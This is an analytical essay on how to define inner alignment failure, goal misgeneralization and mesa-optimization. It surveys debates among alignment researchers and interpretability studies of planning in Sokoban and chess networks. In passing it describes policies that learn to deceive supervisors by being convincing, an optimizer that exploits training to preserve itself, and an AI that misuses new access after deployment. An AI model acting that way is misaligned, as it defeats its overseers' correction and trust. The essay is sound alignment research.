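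The proof is short if the agent can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mix of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can construct, and it requires the reward to be correct in all of them. In experiments on small grid worlds, standard training produced goal misgeneralization. Existing adversarial training methods were less prone to it but did not always find a policy with low worst-case regret.

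### When the objective restates the policy

The main objection to behavioral definitions is that an objective can simply repeat what the agent does. Let π(s) be the action an agent takes in situation s, and define:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), 0 otherwise.

The agent earns the maximum of this reward in every situation, just as the bottle cap did with its own trivial function. Koch and Langosco concluded that if the behavioral objective is inferred perfectly from unlimited behavior, on the assumption that the agent acts optimally, then every robustness failure counts as a failure of objectives and none as a failure of capability.

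Other ways of defining the behavioral objective have their own problems. We could allow for mistakes when inferring the objective from behavior, but we would then have to decide which behavior is a mistake and which reflects an unusual preference. We could use only a limited set of observations, such as those from training, but many objectives would fit them and predict different behavior in new situations. We could instead measure capability against the base objective, but an agent that gets lost would then count as failing in both capability and alignment.

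The objection defeats at least one published definition as written. Armstrong and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs if, for some reward R′, the agent behaves like an R′-maximizer in both the training and test environments, while an R-maximizer would behave this way only in training. Suppose an agent does well in training and then jams itself into a corner in the test environment. Taking R_π as R′ satisfies the definition, so the agent's behavior counts as goal misgeneralization, although the definition was meant to exclude such breakdowns.

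The other two definitions hold up better. In the grid test by Langosco and colleagues, the candidate goals were squares on the grid, so R_π wasn't among them. Even in a larger set of goals, a reward that had to list an action for every situation could receive a very low prior. In their examples, Shah and colleagues required the model to score close to the best possible on a non-trivial task, and staying in a corner is presumably trivial. But both definitions work because somebody has decided in advance which goals are reasonable.

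Readers of *2-D Robustness* asked whether any failure is purely one of capability. One suggested an image classifier fooled by a doctored picture of a panda, but another asked why that isn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". A better example was a robot that plans by search and fails on a hard new task because its search can't find a good plan. Its designers know that it aimed at the right thing because they wrote its reward, but someone who saw only its movements could still infer a strange objective that the movements served perfectly. The clearest example of a capability failure therefore relies on knowledge of the robot's internals, which behavioral definitions are meant to avoid.

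### Whether a spectrum is enough

Koch and Langosco accepted that behavior alone does not allow a sharp division. They replied that failures range from models becoming inept to models competently pursuing something else, and that these extremes differ enough for the distinction to be useful. An agent that runs through a permeable wall 114 times out of 114 is near the competent end, while one that jitters in a corner is near the inept end.

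*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that there are real cases between capability failures and goal failures. It considers agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Reducing an agent's false beliefs about which targets are reachable should reduce both kinds of failure, because judging a target requires the agent to know its own abilities, and an agent that judges better also favors fewer bad targets. A single internal fault can therefore lead to either kind of failure. The paper calls the division into capability and goal failures a sensible abstraction "from a behavioral standpoint".

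But the reply does not answer the objection by itself. Placing an agent on the spectrum requires knowing how competently it pursues its objective, and R_π makes every agent perfectly competent. Unless objectives like R_π are ruled out first, all agents fall at the same end of the spectrum, even if its boundary is vague.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* proposed a partial solution that measures how capable the agent is in the new setting. The evaluator infers a reward from the agent's behavior there, trains a fresh system until it does as well on that reward, and counts the training steps. An agent stuck in a corner would rate as barely capable, even if the inferred reward only restated its policy, because staying in a corner takes far fewer steps to learn than crossing a CoinRun level. However, the measurement could wrongly rate an agent with fixed but arbitrary moves as highly capable, since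 a fresh system might need a long time to learn to reproduce them.

Prediction is a better test. The rankings that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents consist of one score per object, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

These rankings correctly predicted most of the agents' choices between pairs left out of the fitting, which an objective that merely restated the recorded choices could not do. For each agent, 24 scores summarized 276 comparisons between pairs of objects, so they captured a regularity in the agent's behavior that a list of its actions would not.

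The behavioral definition still works if it counts only objectives that are much simpler than the behavior they explain and that correctly predict behavior not used to infer them. "Go right" passes this test in CoinRun because it predicted what would happen at a wall the agents had never been able to cross. "Stay in this corner" may pass for an agent that returns there from everywhere, in which case it is reasonable to say that the agent has a wrong goal. No such objective will predict much about an agent that gets stuck wherever it happens to be. The drawback is that goal misgeneralization becomes a matter of degree and depends on which objectives an observer thinks to try. Two careful observers could disagree about the agent that chased pictures of keys without either being mistaken.

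Shah's broader approach depends less on this repair. Its second step is to make sure that a model behaves acceptably in all situations, and designers can work on that without deciding whether a given disaster came from a bad objective or poor capabilities. But if "inner alignment failure" covers every catastrophic generalization, it also covers a self-driving car that crashes because it can't handle snow. Ngo had objected to a broad definition for the same reason. To exclude such accidents, a definition has to distinguish capabilities from objectives, which requires some limit on what counts as an objective.

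## Definitions based on goals or on incomplete training

A definition of inner alignment failure can require the model to have a goal that differs from the base objective, but not require a search. This would exclude accidents such as a self-driving car crashing in the snow, which need not involve a wrong goal. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, defended roughly this definition when Barnett complained that the paper's own definition was too narrow.

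### Mikulik's two claims

Mikulik thought that discussions of mesa-optimizers conflated two claims, which he labeled "Optimisers" and "Mesa≠Base". Optimisers is the claim that capable agents are well described as optimizers. Mesa≠Base is the claim that, however these agents are best described, their own goals generally differ from the reward. He was happy to drop Optimisers but wanted to keep Mesa≠Base. If Barnett is right that humans don't fit the 2019 definition of an optimizer, they are a counterexample to Optimisers but not to Mesa≠Base, since people plainly want things other than reproductive success. Mikulik regretted that the term "mesa-optimizer" combines the two claims, and admitted that he usually used it loosely himself, for any agent with goals of its own.

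Rohin Shah suggested that if the 2019 definition doesn't even fit humans, researchers should fall back on the term "malign generalization" until they find a better view. Mikulik objected that this term doesn't mention goals, so it leaves out a possible explanation of the failure, which is that a system competently pursuing goals unrelated to its reward may bring about outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by that reward. He also expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents are structured, though he wasn't sure that mesa-optimization was the right one. Barnett answered that when people don't understand a phenomenon, a plain description of it is safer than a model that is probably wrong. Mikulik accepted this principle but thought it was a reason to avoid the word "optimization", which brought in too much theory, and not the word "goals".

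One could object that without a good theory of goals, even Mesa≠Base treats goals as more real than anyone has reason to. Mikulik replied that anyone who finds talk of goals meaningful can distinguish a system's goal from the criterion that selected the system. That seems right, but it shows only that the two can differ. Whether they usually do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the training. An agent trained in mazes full of blue doors and red buckets might well end up with exactly the goal that its reward specifies, even though the goal and the selection criterion would still be distinct concepts.

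### Shah's three levels

In the same exchange, Shah set out three things that a person might worry about:

1. The trained model generalizes badly in some arbitrary way.
2. It generalizes badly in such a way that it makes sense to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective.
3. It contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world, and an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes).

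The car in the snow reaches only the first level. Barnett's key collector reaches the second, and a maze agent reaches the third if it compares routes by whether they end at something red.

Shah thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worried about explicit search. He wanted them to worry about the middle case and test their proposed solutions against it. Ideally a solution would also handle every kind of bad generalization, but he expected that most would not, and he didn't consider that fatal. If people were going to worry about the wrong level by accident, he preferred that it be the most general one. This is a sensible precaution, because a method designed for the third level can miss the key collector, which a method that handles every bad generalization would also handle. Mikulik said he basically agreed and usually had the middle case in mind.

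### Goals as predictions and goals as mechanisms

The middle level depends on when it "makes sense" to call a model goal-directed. Shah's answer was Dennett's intentional stance, by which it makes sense whenever treating the model as if it had goals helps to predict what it will do. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will take her undefended queen by assuming that it is trying to win, without reading its code. The assumption is justified because it helps her predict the program's moves, and it involves no claim about what is inside the program.

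Barnett distinguished this from a second reason for calling something an optimizer, that we have looked inside and found it searching. He suspected that both people and the key collector look like optimizers only from the outside. "It wants keys" is a good first model of the agent, but someone who knows that it follows the wall until a key comes into view can predict more accurately, for example that it will keep following the wall even when a shortcut across the open floor would bring it to a key sooner.

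Mikulik thought goals were more than a way of predicting an agent's behavior. If they were only that, a researcher who learned how the agent worked might have no further use for them. But neuroscientists can study the brain processes that act as goals, and people experience their own goals directly. Barnett agreed, and thought researchers would eventually want an account of how goals figure in an AI system's design because it could help them align the system. Until they had one, he thought they should work abstractly.

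These two ways of understanding goals can give different answers about the same agent. We can predict where Barnett's lander will come down by assuming its goal is to reach red ground, so it has that goal under the intentional stance, at least while its thrusters are wired correctly. But nothing in the lander's three-line rule functions as a goal.

### Internally represented goals

A more exact account of goals as mechanisms comes from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They classify a policy as planning toward internally represented goals if it meets three conditions:

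- It represents high-level features of its environment that its behavior could influence. These are its possible outcomes.
- It represents predictions about which high-level actions would lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently relies on both when it acts, picking actions because it expects them to bring about certain outcomes rather than others. The outcomes it favors in this way are its goals.

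Ngo and colleagues offer evidence that trained policies can meet the first condition. They cite an agent that learned to play Capture the Flag in a first-person shooter game and had a neuron that became active when an opponent took its flag. That alone does not show that the agent had goals, since the neuron could simply trigger a reaction to losing the flag.

The preprint of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses an agent called PlaNet as an example of a system in which all three parts are easy to find. PlaNet learns a representation of the current situation, a model of how actions change the situation, and a model of how much reward each situation brings. At each step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward along the way, and refines its plan. If the reward model has learned robust representations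 of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

PlaNet's programmers built the search themselves and left only these models to training. The 2019 definition concerns searches that training produces, so it is doubtful whether PlaNet counts as a mesa-optimizer. Ngo had a similar doubt about the Go program AlphaGo in the discussion of *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, where he wondered whether a search has to be emergent to count. The goal-based definition doesn't depend on the answer, because PlaNet learned what to aim at and could have learned the wrong thing even though its programmers wrote the search.

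The three conditions also allow for a single network that represents outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its parameters, and they don't require the network to compare several plans. The definition therefore falls between the search-based and behavioral ones.

| Agent | Does it search? | Does it have an internally represented goal? | Does the intentional stance give it a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
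| Compares routes and takes one that ends at something red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works out one route from a stored destination and a learned map | No | Yes, if it predicts where the route leads | Yes |
| Turns toward red whenever red is in view | No | No | Usually |
| Wanders and sometimes bumps into something red | No | No | No |

The preprint describes the inner alignment problem as ensuring that policies learn desirable goals, and it calls a goal aligned to the extent that it matches widespread human preferences about how AI should behave. This compares the goal with what people want, whereas Mikulik compared it with the reward. The agent that was rewarded for reaching doors learned exactly that goal, and so walks into closets. Its goal matches the reward, so there is no gap by Mikulik's comparison, but the goal is undesirable, so inner alignment has failed by the preprint's wording. The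 preprint indeed lists consistently misspecified rewards among the causes of misaligned goals. Its example is a policy whose human supervisors give rewards based on false beliefs, and which therefore learns to be as convincing as possible.

A policy may also have several goals, some aligned and some not. Ngo and colleagues imagine one that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its learned idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can generate many different money-making strategies, some of them will probably meet its standard of honesty but not ours. Asking whether "the" goal of such a policy matches the reward may therefore be misleading. The policy could behave well in nearly every situation because its aligned goal usually restrains the other one.

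### Whether "goal" is clearer than "search"

Demski argues that an effective controller is as concerning as an equally effective searcher. This supports Shah's choice of the middle level, because it makes the consequences matter more than the algorithm. But it is not obvious why a controller that doesn't plan would become good at pursuing something other than the base objective. Such a controller has to get its strategies from training, which rewards progress toward the base objective.

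*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* gives several answers. Realistic controllers must compress what they learn into simpler strategies because they are not lookup tables, and a simple strategy can fit the training cases but generalize incorrectly beyond them, as the key collector's does. A controller might also pick up habits that are useful for many different goals, because those habits recur in effective strategies of all kinds. Finally, a controller could keep its knowledge of a goal separate from its knowledge of the world. Training could then raise its score by improving its knowledge of the world, without ever correcting the goal.

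The last answer is the most worrying because it describes a controller that becomes more capable while its goal stays wrong. It also assumes that the controller represents a goal. Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, thought of inner alignment as a problem about goal-directed agents with misaligned goals. He found it convincing that an agent must represent, or at least comprehend, a complex goal to become extremely good at achieving it, but he didn't think the agent had to search.

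Definitions based on goals help little if "goal" is as vague as "search". In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski called the 2019 definition too vague for formal work because it does not say what an internal search is. He listed other properties that researchers could study instead, including the explicit representation of goals, and proposed a way to judge them. A property is "tight" if showing that a model lacks it is enough to rule out the behavior people fear. Poor generalization is tight, because a model with a strong enough guarantee of generalizing well can't start acting against its users after deployment. A low average error rate is a weaker guarantee, because a model could make its one error when it would do the most damage. Demski therefore suggested weighting errors by their importance.

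He wasn't sure whether explicitly represented goals were tight. The lander suggests that they are not, because it could fly into a crater even after an inspector had correctly certified that it represents no goal. They might still be tight for a narrower class of failures, in which a system works toward the same wrong end by many different means. Demski's point that there is little reason to expect separate bad habits to push in the same direction applies to that class.

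"Goal" is clearer than "search" in one respect. A system that calculates its way to a favored outcome and one that tries a thousand options both have a goal, so nobody has to decide whether Newton's method is a search. In other respects the definition is still vague. Ngo and colleagues require a policy to use its predictions "consistently" but don't say how often that is, and the prisoner who plans his escape for an hour a day is as hard to classify as before. Attributing goals by the intentional stance has the old problem that some objective can be made to fit any behavior. The goal-based definition does allow two independent kinds of evidence, one from behavior and one from inside the network. If an agent's behavior suggests that its goal is to reach red things, researchers can look for a part of the network that represents red things, change it, and see whether the agent heads somewhere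 else.

### Wentworth's argument about incomplete training

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that if the training objective is outer aligned, inner alignment can fail only because training did not fully optimize that objective. He classed failures that appear only in new situations as outer alignment failures.

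His argument uses the policy that is best for the training objective:

π* = the policy π that maximizes E[the sum of the rewards rₜ], averaged over the training distribution

It can be set out in five steps:

1. Outer alignment holds only if every policy that performs well in training also does what people want after deployment.
2. Suppose that training produces a policy that behaves badly after deployment. Either this policy is optimal for the training objective or it isn't.
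3. If it is optimal, then a policy can perform perfectly in training and still behave badly, so by step 1 outer alignment has failed.
4. If it isn't optimal, training has failed to optimize fully.
5. So if outer alignment holds, bad behavior can come only from incomplete optimization.

The reasoning is valid, and none of its steps involves a search. Wentworth's first example is a virus that spreads quickly among rodents on one Pacific island but not on the mainland. The virus itself doesn't optimize anything. Evolution adapted it to the island, and fitness on the island is a poor guide to fitness elsewhere, so he counts this as an outer failure.

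Wentworth's main example compares two human behaviors from the standpoint of evolution. Wanting birth control pills did not reduce anyone's fitness in the ancestral environment, because the pills did not exist. Even perfect optimization for that environment would not have removed the desire, so Wentworth calls birth control an outer alignment failure. Masturbation was possible in that environment and presumably wasted some effort. He argues that humans probably would not do it if evolution had reached the true optimum, which makes it an inner alignment failure. One reader questioned the biology and suggested, while stressing that these were guesses, that masturbation might improve sperm quality or men's health. If so, Wentworth picked a bad example, but the five steps are unaffected.

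Real training almost never reaches the exact optimum, so step 4 applies to nearly every trained model. A red-seeking maze agent that gets stuck once in a thousand training mazes isn't optimal, but getting stuck is not why it later walks to a red bucket. In his evolution example, Wentworth used a better test by considering whether complete optimization would have removed the particular behavior. By that test, the walk to the bucket is not an inner failure, since a perfect red-seeker would also walk to it.

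Wentworth's prototypical example of an inner failure is more extreme than a search that stops early. Some gene variants bias which of a parent's genes reach the offspring, and can spread even if they make the organism somewhat less fit. Similarly, an optimizer that arises during training might exploit a weakness in the training algorithm to preserve itself. On this view, the central task of inner alignment is to develop training algorithms without such weaknesses. Wentworth called the problem conceptually easy because perfect optimization would solve it, though that is generally out of reach in practice.

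### Objections to the first step

The argument depends heavily on step 1, which makes the training environment part of outer alignment. Hubinger and colleagues would classify the red-door agent as an inner failure if it searches. Wentworth would classify it as an outer failure because it earns every available reward in training, even though "reach a door" is the right reward.

Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition would count almost any problem after deployment as outer misalignment. Developers can't reproduce the whole world in training, and in almost all plausible threat scenarios, he wrote, an AI system gains access to capabilities that it lacked in training. An AI system that misuses its first access to a bank account would be like a human with the first birth control pill. Another commenter gave a more extreme example, in which the only difference between training and deployment is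 a 0 attached to every training input and a 1 attached to every later one. A model that behaves well only when the input has a 0 is optimal in training, so under Wentworth's definition the objective is at fault.

Wentworth replied that training environments don't have to match the real world, as long as the whole procedure handles the shifts that matter. He also offered to split his concept of outer alignment into two parts, a good reward function and robustness to new situations. Ngo still objected that researchers had coined "inner alignment" for a particular kind of generalization failure, and that treating generalization as part of outer alignment defeated the term's purpose.

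Hubinger's answer was that his own definition of outer alignment looks only at the objective function, and that the unlimited data it assumes include everything the model will meet after deployment. Wentworth pointed out that unlimited data don't remove the problem, because the mix of cases matters as well. He used the example of a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training hospital, and 70% do in the hospital that later uses the system. If 98% of the data come from the training hospital, the share with cancer is:

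0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

The most accurate single answer for that image is "no cancer", which will be wrong for most such patients in the second hospital. More data in the same proportions would not change this. So Hubinger's definition has to specify a distribution as well as an amount of data. He did this for reinforcement learning by referring to the environment that the model will actually encounter.

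After this exchange, Wentworth concluded that Hubinger and Ngo were using "inner alignment" for generalization error, whether or not the model contained an optimizer. He found their categories reasonable but the names misleading, and restated his argument in their terms:

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization → alignment

From this he inferred that mesa-optimizers add a problem of their own only when they exploit flaws in the training algorithm. That doesn't follow, because the formula shows only that three conditions together are enough for alignment. A mesa-optimizer could still make the second condition much harder to meet, or make violations of it much worse. For example, an agent that plans routes to red things in unfamiliar buildings is more capable when it generalizes wrongly than one that merely turns toward red.

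Wentworth later repeated his view in the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, arguing that malign inner agents are often just a sign that people haven't correctly specified what they want. Demski was more sympathetic this time, and took the argument as further evidence that inner alignment might need a definition separate from the problem of mesa-optimizers.

### The same policy with two diagnoses

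Rauno Arike compared the competing definitions and constructed two cases that show what is unusual about Wentworth's. An agent has to leave a maze, and its policy is to find a green cell and step to the right. If that doesn't take it out, it looks for another green cell and tries again. After deployment, some mazes have no green cell beside the exit, and the agent searches those mazes forever. Arike assumes that the agent is a mesa-optimizer and that its reward is correct.

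| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | Every exit has a green cell to its left | Some exits have no green cell |
| Performance when training stops | Perfect | Imperfect, but the developers accept it |
| Policy | Find green, step right, repeat | The same |
| Hubinger's definition | Inner failure | Inner failure |
| Shah's definition | Inner failure | Unclear |
| Wentworth's definition | Not an inner failure | Inner failure |

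Arike was unsure how Shah would classify case B, because the agent fails after deployment just as it failed in training, so nothing generalizes unexpectedly. Arike also found it somewhat counterintuitive that Wentworth's definition separates two agents with the same objective and reward.

Separating the two cases is still useful for deciding how to correct the agent. More training in the same mazes could work in case B, because the agent is still losing reward there. In case A the agent already gets all the reward available in those mazes, so the developers would have to add different ones. However, nobody can tell the cases apart by studying the agent, no matter how good their tools for reading its parameters, because the cases differ only in how the agent was trained.

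Arike also described a system that doesn't optimize at all. It copies itself until it fills the maze, so one of the copies ends up at the exit. In a much larger maze, it runs out of capacity before reaching the exit, and its only goal appears to have been replication. The search-based definition doesn't apply to this system, and neither does the goal-based one if goals have to be internal mechanisms. The behavioral definition can count it as an inner failure. By Wentworth's reasoning, it is an outer failure like the virus on the island, because it performed perfectly in every training maze.

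## Whether dangerous competence requires search

Whether or not researchers count Barnett's lander as an "inner alignment failure", how dangerous systems work is an empirical question. The restricted search claim, that dangerous competent failures come only from misaligned searches, has two parts. The first is that a system needs an internal search to become competent enough to do serious harm. The second is that when such a system competently does the wrong thing, the fault lies in its search objective. The rover with the excellent route planner fits the first part but, on Barnett's reading, conflicts with the second.

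### Why varied tasks might favor search

Training can improve a model by building in good habits, or by building a procedure that works out what to do in each new situation. Hubinger and colleagues compare these in a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Training applies P bits in total, and the model will face N situations that each require a completely different policy. If the model itself applies x bits in each situation, and producing a model that can do so costs f(x) bits of training, the total for each situation is:

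(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training effort spent on habits is divided among all N situations, whereas the model's own search works only on the situation at hand. Suppose training can supply P = 10,000 bits of optimization, and spending x of them on search yields f(x) = x/100 bits in each situation. The total per situation is then (P − x)/N + f(x). With 10 situations, this is 1,000 − 0.09x, so the best choice is no search. With 1,000 situations, it is 10 + 0.009x, so more search is better. Spending the whole budget on search then gives 100 bits per situation, compared with 10 from habits alone.

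Hubinger and colleagues admit that this model makes many questionable assumptions. Perhaps the most important is the assumption that no two situations have anything useful in common. But a rule such as "follow the wall" solves many mazes, so N can be small even for an agent that meets thousands of them.

Their other argument is that training tends to favor simple models, and a search can be a short way to write down a complicated policy. The list of turns that solves one long maze may be longer than a program that can find a path through any maze. If the preference for simple models is strong enough, training on a single maze could produce a general maze solver.

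They also describe pressures against learning to search. A penalty on running time favors behavior worked out in advance. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it may never produce a search if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance. And in 2019, developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favored doing the optimization during training.

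Chess, Go and shogi seemed to be exceptions. The best programs relied on a hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be the only adequate way to play such games. They wrote that an ordinary network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation. This is one of the few predictions in the debate that researchers have since been able to check.

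Hubinger later remarked that seriously risky capabilities seem to need optimization, which extends the same idea from board games to the real world. One of Barnett's commenters supported this view by asking why humans evolved to search if bundles of heuristics worked equally well in complicated surroundings.

### The cost of searching

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenges the compression argument. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than computer time. The shortest program for a task is often a search, but it can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order.

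Training a neural network involves a different trade-off, because the designers fix the amount of computation in advance. The post imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If this network evaluated 100 candidate plans side by side, each plan would get only 1 million operations per step. A network that used all of its computation to produce one good answer might well do better, and training would then favor it.

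The post allows for exceptions such as randomized mazes, which may have so few regularities to exploit that a direct policy has little advantage and search could do better. Its argument is also compatible with controllers that steer toward an outcome without comparing plans, and according to a footnote, a sufficiently capable one could be as lethal as a system that searches. If the post is right, dangerous systems might therefore still appear, but many of them would be counterexamples to the claim that dangerous competence requires search.

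A commenter defended the link between training and short descriptions by arguing that simple behaviors correspond to more of the possible parameter settings, so an algorithm that starts from random parameters is more likely to end up with a simple behavior. The author replied that gradient descent favors functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, which is different from having a short description. The author offered a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Neither had a result about large networks that would settle the matter.

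Another commenter thought a bundle of heuristics could not have built printing presses or steam engines without a very long period of trial and error. The author instead credited human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. But an inventor's apprentice who copies a steam engine benefits from designs someone else tried and rejected, so culture may only move the search from one person to another.

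John Wentworth used "search" more broadly, to mean any method that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. On his account, trying actions one by one is a very inefficient form of search, and skilled human problem solvers spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. The author preferred a narrower meaning, under which people who evaluate a few dozen possibilities are "not very search-like". Wentworth's meaning makes the first part of the search claim more plausible but less informative. A system that could cause disasters in many unfamiliar settings would have to solve many kinds of problems, so it would count as a searcher almost by definition.

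Under the narrower meaning, the two sides disagree about whether a direct policy that fits within a model's computing budget can handle situations as varied as those in which a system could do serious harm. Hubinger and colleagues doubt it because they expect new situations to require new solutions. The post's author expects enough regularities for direct policies to exploit, and cites AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as a likely example of great skill without evaluating many options.

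Barnett's argument doesn't depend on this premise. On his reading, the rover's fault lies outside its search, so he has a reply even if the first part of the search claim is true.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have looked for planning in a network design called the DRC, which updates its internal state several times before each move. The DRC learns from rewards, without being programmed to plan. It receives +1 for each box placed on a target and +10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step.

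The behavior of a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban gives some reason to suspect planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that the network's success rate rose by 4.7% when they gave it six extra steps to process the opening position. Without the extra steps, it sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box. Forcing it to wait six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that the walking gave it time to compute.

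Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC using probes, simple classifiers that read one kind of information from a network's internal activity. Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an appealing route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, though they relied on selected examples.

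They then tested whether the plans affect behavior and found that they help cause the network's moves. In 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one, they changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the way to go. When the routes were for the agent's own movement, it took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. For box routes, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time on average.

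An agent can follow a plan without ever comparing it with another. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguished having a plan from searching, which requires choosing among several plans by their predicted value. They found strong evidence that the network has a plan, since a probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no representation of each plan's value. The extra time the network needed on each level also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, explores on that level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

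Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), however, looked more closely at the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that parts of its memory each hold a map of the grid for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means a box there will move in that direction. Learned connections extend a path by one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a path and erase it. Clearing these maps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other parts of the memory reduced it by 10.5%.

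The maps also compete. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut the other off. When the researchers cut the connections between the two maps, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network holds two candidates and selects one.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist and that they had found one. Their claim that the network compares candidates is well supported, but their claim that it has an explicit objective is more doubtful. The strength of a path works like a score, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. However, the training reward penalizes every step, and path strengths do not record length. Short routes usually win only because they connect a box to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Its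 preference for short routes is therefore a by-product of how the search runs.

They treat the missing step penalty as a difference between the learned objective and the training reward. This difference might already count as misalignment under the 2019 wording, but they call it benign, and the network still pushes boxes onto targets. They found a plausible mesa-optimizer but no harmful mesa-objective.

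### Chess without a programmed search

Chess offers a test of the 2019 prediction. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates of Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each of 15.3 billion moves. To play, a short program uses the network to score every legal move and picks the move with the highest score. The program never tries out the opponent's possible replies.

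The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in its training data, so memory cannot explain its skill. Programmed search still helps. In a tournament between programs, the move-choosing network of another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2292 by itself and 2858 when it guided a search with 400 simulations per move.

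So a network can play very strong chess without a hand-written search around it. Ruoss and colleagues tested how well their network plays, which does not reveal whether its layers carry out a search of their own. The only comparison of candidates they describe is the programmed choice among legal moves, which uses a score they selected. The network's skill came from about 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. Like the prisoner who memorized an escape plan, it benefited from a search that took place elsewhere, although it can apply what it learned to positions that were not in its training data.

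In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela. Without Leela's usual search, this network has a Lichess rating of over 2600. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network doesn't, and used them in three kinds of tests.

In one test, researchers replaced the network's activity at a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position. If this made the right move less likely, the activity at that square mattered. The square where the player's next piece would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most. Replacing its activity in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the equivalent drop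 was from 50% to about 37%.

One component also carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the future square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

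These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show search, because the study followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Neither study identifies an objective by which the network ranks those sequences.

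Hubinger and colleagues' prediction was therefore fairly accurate, since a network trained to choose good chess moves learned at least part of what a tree search does. But Leela's network learned by imitating the results of a programmed search, which may have made it unusually likely to learn to search. Jenner and colleagues add that chess may favor looking ahead more than most tasks do.

### When the rest of the network overrides the look-ahead

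A later study of Leela's network bears on the second part of the search claim. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles had a solution that ends in checkmate.

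They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. A probe could still read the future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The difference was in the last layers, which favored cautious moves over the sacrifices and attacks that win puzzles. When the researchers changed the activity of a late layer to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

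The training objective did not cause these mistakes either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles, the procedure put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of cases it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the chosen move. The network probably learned caution because it usually works in training games, and then applied it in rare positions where it doesn't.

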